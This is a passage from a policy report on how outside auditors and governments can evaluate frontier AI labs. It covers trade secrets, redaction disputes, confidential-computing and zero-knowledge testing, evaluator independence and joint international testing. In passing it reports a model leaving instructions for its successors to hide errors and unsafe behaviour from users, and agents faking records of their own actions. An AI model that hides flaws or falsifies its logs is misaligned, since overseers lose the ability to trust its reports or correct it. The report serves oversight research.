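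Trade secrets may be easier to steal from an auditor than from the developer. METR disclosed two security incidents from the first half of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

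Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. Reuters reported in October that the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and the ban would make qualified evaluators, who are already scarce, even harder to find.

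Trade secrets can also leak through a foreign auditor's government. Officials could order the auditor to hand over what it learned, or could pass the information to a company in their own country. A journalist could also request it under a freedom of information law. Legal protections reduce these risks. The AI Act binds EU officials to professional secrecy, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information received in confidence. But the developer would be relying on foreign courts to enforce these protections.

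The audit report itself can reveal trade secrets. This risk is the hardest to manage, because a report that omits everything sensitive may also omit the reasons for its conclusions.

### When the secret is also the evidence

John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety group Palisade Research, has described a case where an auditor needs a company's secrets, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If a new model does well on a test of whether models resist shutdown, an outsider needs the training data and logs to tell whether the company trained it to do well on that test.

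Training records can also show behaviour that isn't visible in the finished product. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling its future versions to conceal errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor looking for more cases would have to read the records of the training runs, and would learn a good deal about how OpenAI trains its models.

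Auditors also need computing records to check for undisclosed training runs, but a competitor could use the same records to work out how efficiently the company trains. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company can't publish, and gives this as a reason to let evaluators see them privately. Private access solves the problem only if the evaluators can then tell the public enough about what they found.

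### The October dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

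Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators got to know its models. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

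Older contracts had given the companies more control. Reuters saw one that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, a condition METR disclosed at the top of the post. Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason for legal review, but it is less clearly a reason to require the communications team's approval.

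On 15 October Anthropic described three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. The top tier adds access like an employee's. METR is in this tier, and six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its internal design).

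These terms address much of the criticism in METR's case, but less for auditors starting now. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, and a new auditor from Nairobi or Canberra would presumably start there too. A government is also unlikely to give a foreign company the right to approve its findings.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, collected the terms.

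| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a wider study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
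| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed on secrecy. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

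The rule on statements by employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting this rule. An employee may be mistaken, or may mention a secret without realising it, and formal confirmation lets the company correct the record. But if a researcher tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning, and nobody wrote it down, OpenAI could decline to confirm the account. Readers would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

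Employees may also hesitate to come forward. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A month earlier, the company had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this, and the Associated Press reported that they feared the dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with speaking out.

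All three see the November terms as a retreat from the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The terms do fall short of the promise, but they improve on the June arrangement in one important respect, because Apollo can tell readers when and how OpenAI has limited its work. Mowshowitz sees a larger gap in that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the main things a foreign government would want to know.

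### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reasons included that the models were unlikely to have dangerous hidden abilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. Anthropic cut some material from the public version but gave METR the internal version.

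Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

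The withheld examples therefore mattered for judging how long Anthropic's conclusion would hold. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too, but if it is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the next model could be unsafe. A foreign ministry with only the public version might have accepted the conclusion and been too confident that it would still hold the following year.

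Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers relied only on the internal report. They could correct the public's understanding of the monitoring, but could not check whether Anthropic's own understanding was complete.

Redactions mattered more in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that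 METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details out of a public report, but it doesn't explain why a government official who had agreed to keep them secret should not see them.

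Having more people look at this evidence would help, because its meaning is unclear. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had raised the general problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that it is hard to build safety standards on judgments outsiders can't examine. An accountant's private opinion carries weight partly because accountants agree on how to check a balance sheet, but AI evaluators don't yet have that kind of agreement.

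METR's practice of stating whether redactions affected its conclusions is a useful partial remedy. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In November of the same year, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A ministry reading both could see that the November findings depend much more on trust in METR.

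### Running private tests on private weights

When the question is how a model behaves, technology can replace some of this trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a computer. The chip encrypts the area's memory so that other programs, and ideally even the computer's owner, can't read it. Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using such hardware for safety tests. In outline, an audit of this kind would work as follows:

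1. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program, which may output only certain results, such as a score. Both can read its code.
2. The chip loads the program into the protected area and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature, which tells them that genuine hardware is running the agreed program. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Only the program can decrypt them.
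4. The program takes a fingerprint of the weights, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the program, the questions and the weights. Anyone can check the signature later.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on questions it hasn't seen. A government could use classified questions, for example about biological weapons. If the machine running the test were in California, a British auditor could get the result without the weights leaving the United States or any foreigner seeing them. This would probably avoid the export problem that arises when an inspector views weights directly.

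Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on Llama 3.1, a model with published weights. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for larger models and longer texts. But they used models small enough for a single chip. A frontier model runs on many chips, so the system also has to protect the traffic between them.

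Security is a bigger worry than speed. In 2024 researchers defeated AMD's version of the technology with about $10 of equipment. Their attack, BadRAM, made a memory module misreport its size, and AMD issued a fix. The following year another team used a device costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from newer Intel and AMD machines, which could let an attacker forge the signed statement. Such attacks generally require physical access to the machine, which the developer usually has in an audit because it owns the machine. Running the audit in a neutral data centre, or on a machine that both sides guard, would be safer.

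As Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, everyone also has to trust the hardware makers. The main ones, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. A European auditor testing an American model would be relying on a company under the same government as the developer, and China might refuse to rely on such a company.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check a model's answers without seeing its weights or relying on a chipmaker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short number calculated from the weights that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. The auditor sends a question, and the developer returns the model's answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it.

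Running a model is a very long series of additions and multiplications. The developer's software encodes these steps as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1, and sets up an equation between them that holds for every value of x only if every step is correct. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before learning which value the auditor will check. If d is the highest power of x in the equation and the auditor picks at random from p possible values, then:

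chance that a false calculation passes the check ≤ d / p

If d is one million and p is about 10^76, a common size in cryptography, that chance is at most one in 10^70. Real systems combine many such checks and add random numbers to hide the weights.

Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, whereas an ordinary run takes seconds. The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes, so sending it to an auditor abroad would be easy. But at 15 minutes each, 1,000 questions would take more than ten days on the same hardware. Newer methods and more chips reduce the wait, but frontier models are much larger and agents may work for hours on a single task, both of which increase it.

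The developer also has to see each question to run the model on it, so zero-knowledge proofs can't keep the auditor's test secret. For now, they suit a few important answers, such as one a regulator and a company disagree about. Protected hardware is much more practical for a full set of tests.

### What the technology leaves out

Both methods link an answer to a particular set of weights, but a developer could submit one model for the audit and sell another. For public products, Schnabl and colleagues propose running the product in protected hardware too, so that customers can check that its fingerprint matches that of the audited model. Each update to the weights would change the fingerprint and require a new audit. The method also works only for models the company admits to having. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case was internal, so no customer could have checked it.

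A fixed test program is also less flexible than a person. An experienced tester who sees a strange answer tries something new, but if the program outputs only scores, nobody sees the strange answer. The two sides could agree to release full transcripts, though each transcript would reveal more about the model to the auditor.

A computer can fingerprint each log entry as it arrives, so that any later change can be detected. This doesn't prove that the computer recorded everything or that the entries were true. When OpenAI's agents faked records of their own actions in July, fingerprints would have shown only that the fake entries had not changed since the agents wrote them. No proof can establish whether an employee is telling the truth or why a manager approved a release.

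Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to limit what the people who handle that evidence can take away. The company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize documents that the auditors may not see. Inspectors of weapons sites have long used similar compromises. METR's trouble with AI readers at OpenAI suggests that auditors should be able to check at least a random sample of these summaries against the originals.

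Brundage and colleagues also propose two versions of the final report, a redacted one for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. In an international audit, it is difficult to decide which country's regulators should get the full report. A developer might agree to let one named official from each market state read it in a secure room, without taking a copy. That would protect the secrets less well than giving the report only to the home state, but each official could at least tell ministers whether the redactions hid anything alarming.

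### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict what a government can demand to see. The USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, took effect in 2020. Its Article 19.16 forbids each country to require access to source code owned by a person or company from another member country as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The article also protects algorithms "expressed in that source code". Governments wrote such clauses partly to stop countries from forcing companies to hand over technology in return for market access.

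The article has an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Canadian government website, a Canadian regulator could demand the relevant code under this exception. A law requiring every American developer to submit its training code before selling a model in Canada would be much harder to defend, because it would not be tied to a specific case.

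The exception covers making code available "to the regulatory body", so it might not cover a Canadian law that required American companies to show code to private audit firms. Canada could argue that a firm acting on the regulator's orders counts as part of the regulator, but the text doesn't settle this.

It is also unclear whether the article covers weights. It doesn't mention them, and they come from training, whereas programmers write source code. A regulator could therefore argue that the article doesn't cover weights. A developer could answer that a model is useless without its weights, so protecting the short program that runs them while exposing the weights would defeat the article's purpose. Logs, safety documents and interviews are easier cases, because none is source code unless someone has copied code into it.

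The source code clauses have limited reach. The EU has no trade agreement with the United States that contains one, so the AI Act can mention source code openly. The 2005 trade agreement between the United States and Australia has no such clause either. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan, protects only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It lacks the exception for regulators found in the USMCA, but the United States is not a member, so American developers can't rely on the pact.

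In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave more room for regulating technology at home. The USMCA's digital trade chapter doesn't apply to government purchasing, so a Canadian ministry that wants an independent audit with access to source code can make it a condition of buying the model.

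## Who should sit on the audit team?

An international audit team needs people who understand frontier models, have no reason to please the developer and are acceptable to several governments. Few people meet all three requirements. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months, yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. Many people with the right skills learned them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a strict rule against ties to developers would exclude much of the field.

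### What independence consists of

An auditor can be independent of a developer in some respects but not others. Independence is easier to judge by asking several narrower questions whose answers outsiders can check.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The appointment, and who else could have refused it |
| Who pays? | Fees, donations and free computing |
| Who employs the team's members? | Current jobs, recent jobs and job offers |
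| Who decides whether the auditor comes back? | The length of the contract and the grounds for ending it |
| Who controls the report? | Clauses on approval and redaction |
| Which government could give the auditor orders? | Public employers, security clearances and laws that compel people to share information |

How auditors are chosen may matter as much as their financial ties, which get the most attention. Reuters points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A company could pick an honest evaluator that is weak in the area where the company has the most to hide, and this would not appear on any disclosure form.

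An auditor's loyalty to a government matters most when an audit crosses a border. AISI's testers are independent of Anthropic, but they work for the British government. The National Cyber Security Centre, which worked on the advice to British companies after AISI's tests, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An American official could therefore wonder whether a flaw found by AISI might reach British intelligence before the developer fixed it.

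An auditor's employer and legal duties are better evidence of loyalty than nationality. Governments tend to judge by nationality because passports are easy to check, but a British citizen may have spent twenty years at Californian technology companies, and an American may work for a foreign ministry.

A country can also have people on a team without having much control over its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint government test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan staff wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and co-authored the report, but Britain and Singapore led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. The paper therefore adds two conditions to the usual idea of independence. Evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and they must have the resources to continue over time.

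### The evaluators' letter and AEF-1

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, a group of twelve research organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They set out five conditions:

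1. No frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
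4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The conditions let the companies choose the evaluator, and none of them deals with ties to governments. The fifth could also be impossible to meet across a border, because a developer might need an export licence for much of the access required to put a foreign evaluator on the same footing as a senior employee.

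The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the forum published in 2025, as an example of more detailed terms. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, heads governance at Transluce and chairs the forum, so evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the standard says evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model, enough time and computing power, and control over their methods and how they present their results. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and complete a checklist about their ties.

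### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members are not independent enough to reassure the public. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes a pattern in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded those companies' inspectors. His argument is about this structure and how the public would see it, and he does not accuse particular people of bending their findings.

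People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. Five days after his first post, he published a second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists the standard's loopholes.

The clearest loophole is in AEF-1's checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that one member of METR's team for its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

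Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A pending job offer is surely such a conflict. METR seems to have disclosed this one, since Bak-Coleman's evidence is a link to the disclosures in METR's report. The forum could fix the checklist by adding a question about past jobs and current offers. It would be harder to decide whether someone negotiating a job with a company should assess that company at all.

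Another gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor to control the evaluator, though it forbids the developer under examination to do so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public record doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

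Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, also has financial links to Anthropic. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The donors attached no restrictions, and Transluce removes anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. This partly answers Bak-Coleman's complaint about hidden funders, because readers can see the figures. But the rule applies to Transluce's staff and their families, not its donors, whose investments could still create a conflict.

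The hope of future access is harder to deal with. A company can influence an evaluator it neither owns nor pays, because it can invite someone else next time. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot solve this problem, and the provisions he quotes, on control and disclosure, support him. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR admitted that it worried about discouraging future invitations while drafting its Hugging Face report, which is direct evidence of this pressure. Better disclosure would not remove the pressure, but having someone other than the company choose the next auditor would ease it.

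### Faculty and METR

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a British AI firm owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

Faculty had more than 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, and it had worked on model safety for OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, according to AI Spectrum India. But Accenture's other business with Anthropic appears to break the letter's first condition. Research Live's *Accenture and Anthropic expand partnership to grow businesses’ AI adoption* reports that Accenture planned to train about 30,000 people on Claude, and the two companies launched a joint product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report on Claude could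 therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, according to HFS Research's *Stress-test Accenture’s end-to-end AI story before it lands on your shortlist*.

Accenture could reply that it is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, whereas a small evaluator might go bankrupt, and that it has a reputation to protect with many other clients. These are good points about payment, but they don't resolve the conflict over sales. Accenture could reduce that conflict by publishing how much it earns from work involving Anthropic and by having Faculty's evaluators report to a manager with no part in that business.

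Anthropic has conceded that funding its own evaluator is not ideal. When it announced the payments, it also said it would prefer a different system (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In the long term, it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources" (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

METR uses its own money for its work inside Anthropic. It refuses funding from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, though it accepts free use of their models for testing. A company therefore can't punish METR for a harsh report in the most obvious way, by withdrawing funding. But David Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

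In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The same is true of Faculty, and of AISI under its voluntary agreement.

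METR's harsh October review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that METR can be critical despite these social ties. A team without such ties might have been harsher, but it might also have understood less of what it saw.

### Government testers, firms and non-profits

| | Government testers | Commercial firms | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High at AISI, but scarce in most countries | Large staffs and audit experience; knowledge of frontier models varies | Often deep knowledge of frontier models, but small teams |
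| Security clearance | Common at home, but may not count abroad | Some, especially at firms with defence clients | Usually little |
| Funding | Taxes | Fees, often from the company under audit | Donations and free use of models |
| Main source of pressure | Ministers and allied governments | Other business with the developer | Donors, former colleagues and the hope of another invitation |

Security clearance matters because some tests involve classified knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. The United States normally clears only its own citizens. A cleared auditor may be safer with secrets but less willing to contradict the government that granted the clearance, since losing it could mean losing the job.

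Keeping secrets safe also depends on the institution that holds them. After this spring's attacks on METR, a government could reasonably worry about leaving a frontier lab's secrets with a small non-profit.

A mixed team has an advantage because no one party can pressure all its members. For example, a developer could cut off a consulting firm's other contracts but has no such power over a civil servant, and a minister who could order the civil servant to drop an inquiry could not give that order to a foreign non-profit.

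### Employees who talk to auditors

An audit team also depends on its contacts at the company it inspects. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in early October, had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking secrets, which he denies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the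 researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It gave no details, because it generally keeps employment matters private. The full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

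The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and a company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But the case is likely to affect future audits either way, because employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say less.

A developer and its auditors could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing what staff may share, and with whom. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling legal protections and access to staff before a review begins. In mid-October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees, according to CNA. The evaluators also ask for private conversations in their letter, but its protection against retaliation covers only evaluators. It should also cover employees who answer their questions within the agreed rules.

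### An illustration: twelve auditors from three countries

Suppose a laboratory in country A sells its models in countries B and C, and all three governments want one audit they can rely on. In a hypothetical audit team, each country supplies four members.

| Role | Members | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | One from B | Everything except the weights and training code |
| Model testers | One each from A, B and C | The models' outputs and activations, with safeguards on and off |
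| Training specialists | One from A, one from B | Weights and training code, at the laboratory |
| Log investigators | One from B, one from C | Complete logs, without customers' data |
| Interviewers | One from A, one from C | Staff, safety documents and records of release decisions |
| Security specialist | One from A | How the laboratory guards its weights |
| Report writer | One from C | Everything except the weights, training code and security arrangements |

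People from at least two countries see each kind of evidence. Only the specialist from A and the chair, who is from B, see the security arrangements, because a thief could use them. Nobody from country C sees the weights, so C has to rely on the specialist from B. In return, C's citizen writes the report.

The training and security specialists come from government institutes because they need clearance. The log investigators come from non-profits and the interviewers from an audit firm. The chair and the report writer are academics, and the testers come from various employers.

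A panel with one official from each country appoints the team by at least two votes to one. The laboratory pays a fixed fee into a fund that the panel controls, and has no say over who conducts the next audit. Team members disclose jobs, consulting work and job offers from the past four years, and agree not to work for the laboratory for two years after the audit.

The laboratory can object to a member but can't veto one, much as under the EU's rules for outside experts. Country A gets a limited veto, because foreigners need its export licence to see the weights. It may refuse two of B's candidates for training specialist, as governments can already refuse individual nuclear inspectors. If it also denies the third candidate a licence, the first page of the audit report must state that nobody from outside A examined the weights.

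The report writer drafts the text, and members check the parts based on their own work. The laboratory then has 21 days to mark trade secrets, and the panel decides which redactions to accept. Country A makes the final decision on national security redactions, because it probably would not admit the team otherwise. The writer may state which conclusions the redactions affect.

Any member can add a signed dissent, which the chair may not edit. The report must also record who saw the evidence for each conclusion. Suppose the training specialist from A concludes that the laboratory did not train its model to hide abilities during tests, while the specialist from B thinks the evidence is too weak to tell. If all twelve members voted, the result might be eleven to one, even though ten of them had never seen the training code. The report should say that the only two members who saw the code disagreed.

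### How vetoes and nationality rules can empty the team

Suppose twenty people in the three countries could do the training specialists' job, twelve from A, six from B and two from C. If half of those from each country have worked for the laboratory or a competitor in the past four years, excluding them leaves six from A, three from B and one from C.

Country B then has three candidates for its post. If A refuses two of them, B still gets a qualified specialist, but A has in effect chosen which one. If A had an unlimited veto, it could also refuse the third, leaving the post empty and a citizen of A as the only person to examine the weights. The team would still have eleven members and look international, but B and C would have to rely on A's account of the most secret evidence.

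A rule that only citizens of A may see the weights, training code and security arrangements would have the same effect, even if no one refused a candidate. If B and C instead distrusted A's citizens and barred them, the team would lose a third of its members, including its only security specialist. The number of eligible training specialists would fall from ten to four, and A's two refusals would reduce it to two, just enough to fill the two posts.

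The panel could find more specialists by relaxing the four-year rule, but it would then admit people who recently worked for the laboratory or its rivals. One compromise is the policy, cited by Bak-Coleman, that American heart associations follow when they write medical guidelines. An expert with a relevant commercial tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Former employees could likewise explain the training code to the audit team and suggest where to look, while members without such ties decide what the evidence shows.

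## Can countries test together and accept each other's results?

Government testing bodies in several countries already test AI models together. Accepting each other's results is a much bigger step, and no public agreement commits any of them to do so.

### The Network

The main forum for joint testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

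The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped "safety" from the name and focused their work on the science of measurement and evaluation. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI (2026) said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network's discussions.

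The Network cannot order a developer to provide a model, or a member to share one. AISI's voluntary agreements and the AI Office's legal powers belong to those bodies alone. Membership did not help AISI in September 2026, when the United States, a fellow member, asked developers to withhold new models from it.

### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. They focused on testing methods and were not audits of a developer, so the testers did not examine any company's records, security or release decisions. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the second exercise, warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that a system is safe or fit for release.

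In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the three teams then exchanged code and logs. They found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

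On a reading test, the Americans scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American score was higher because their team had spent more time improving the instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake. Their score is the better guide to what the model can do with expert help, and the British score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

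The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether two models' safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. A third model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the humans more than 5% of the time in six languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Most of these disagreements arose when it accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

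Differences in law also caused problems. One question tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers noted that the poem came out of copyright in Canada in 2016, so the question was not a valid test there. Two countries can therefore disagree about whether the same model output is acceptable.

### Testing AI agents in July 2025

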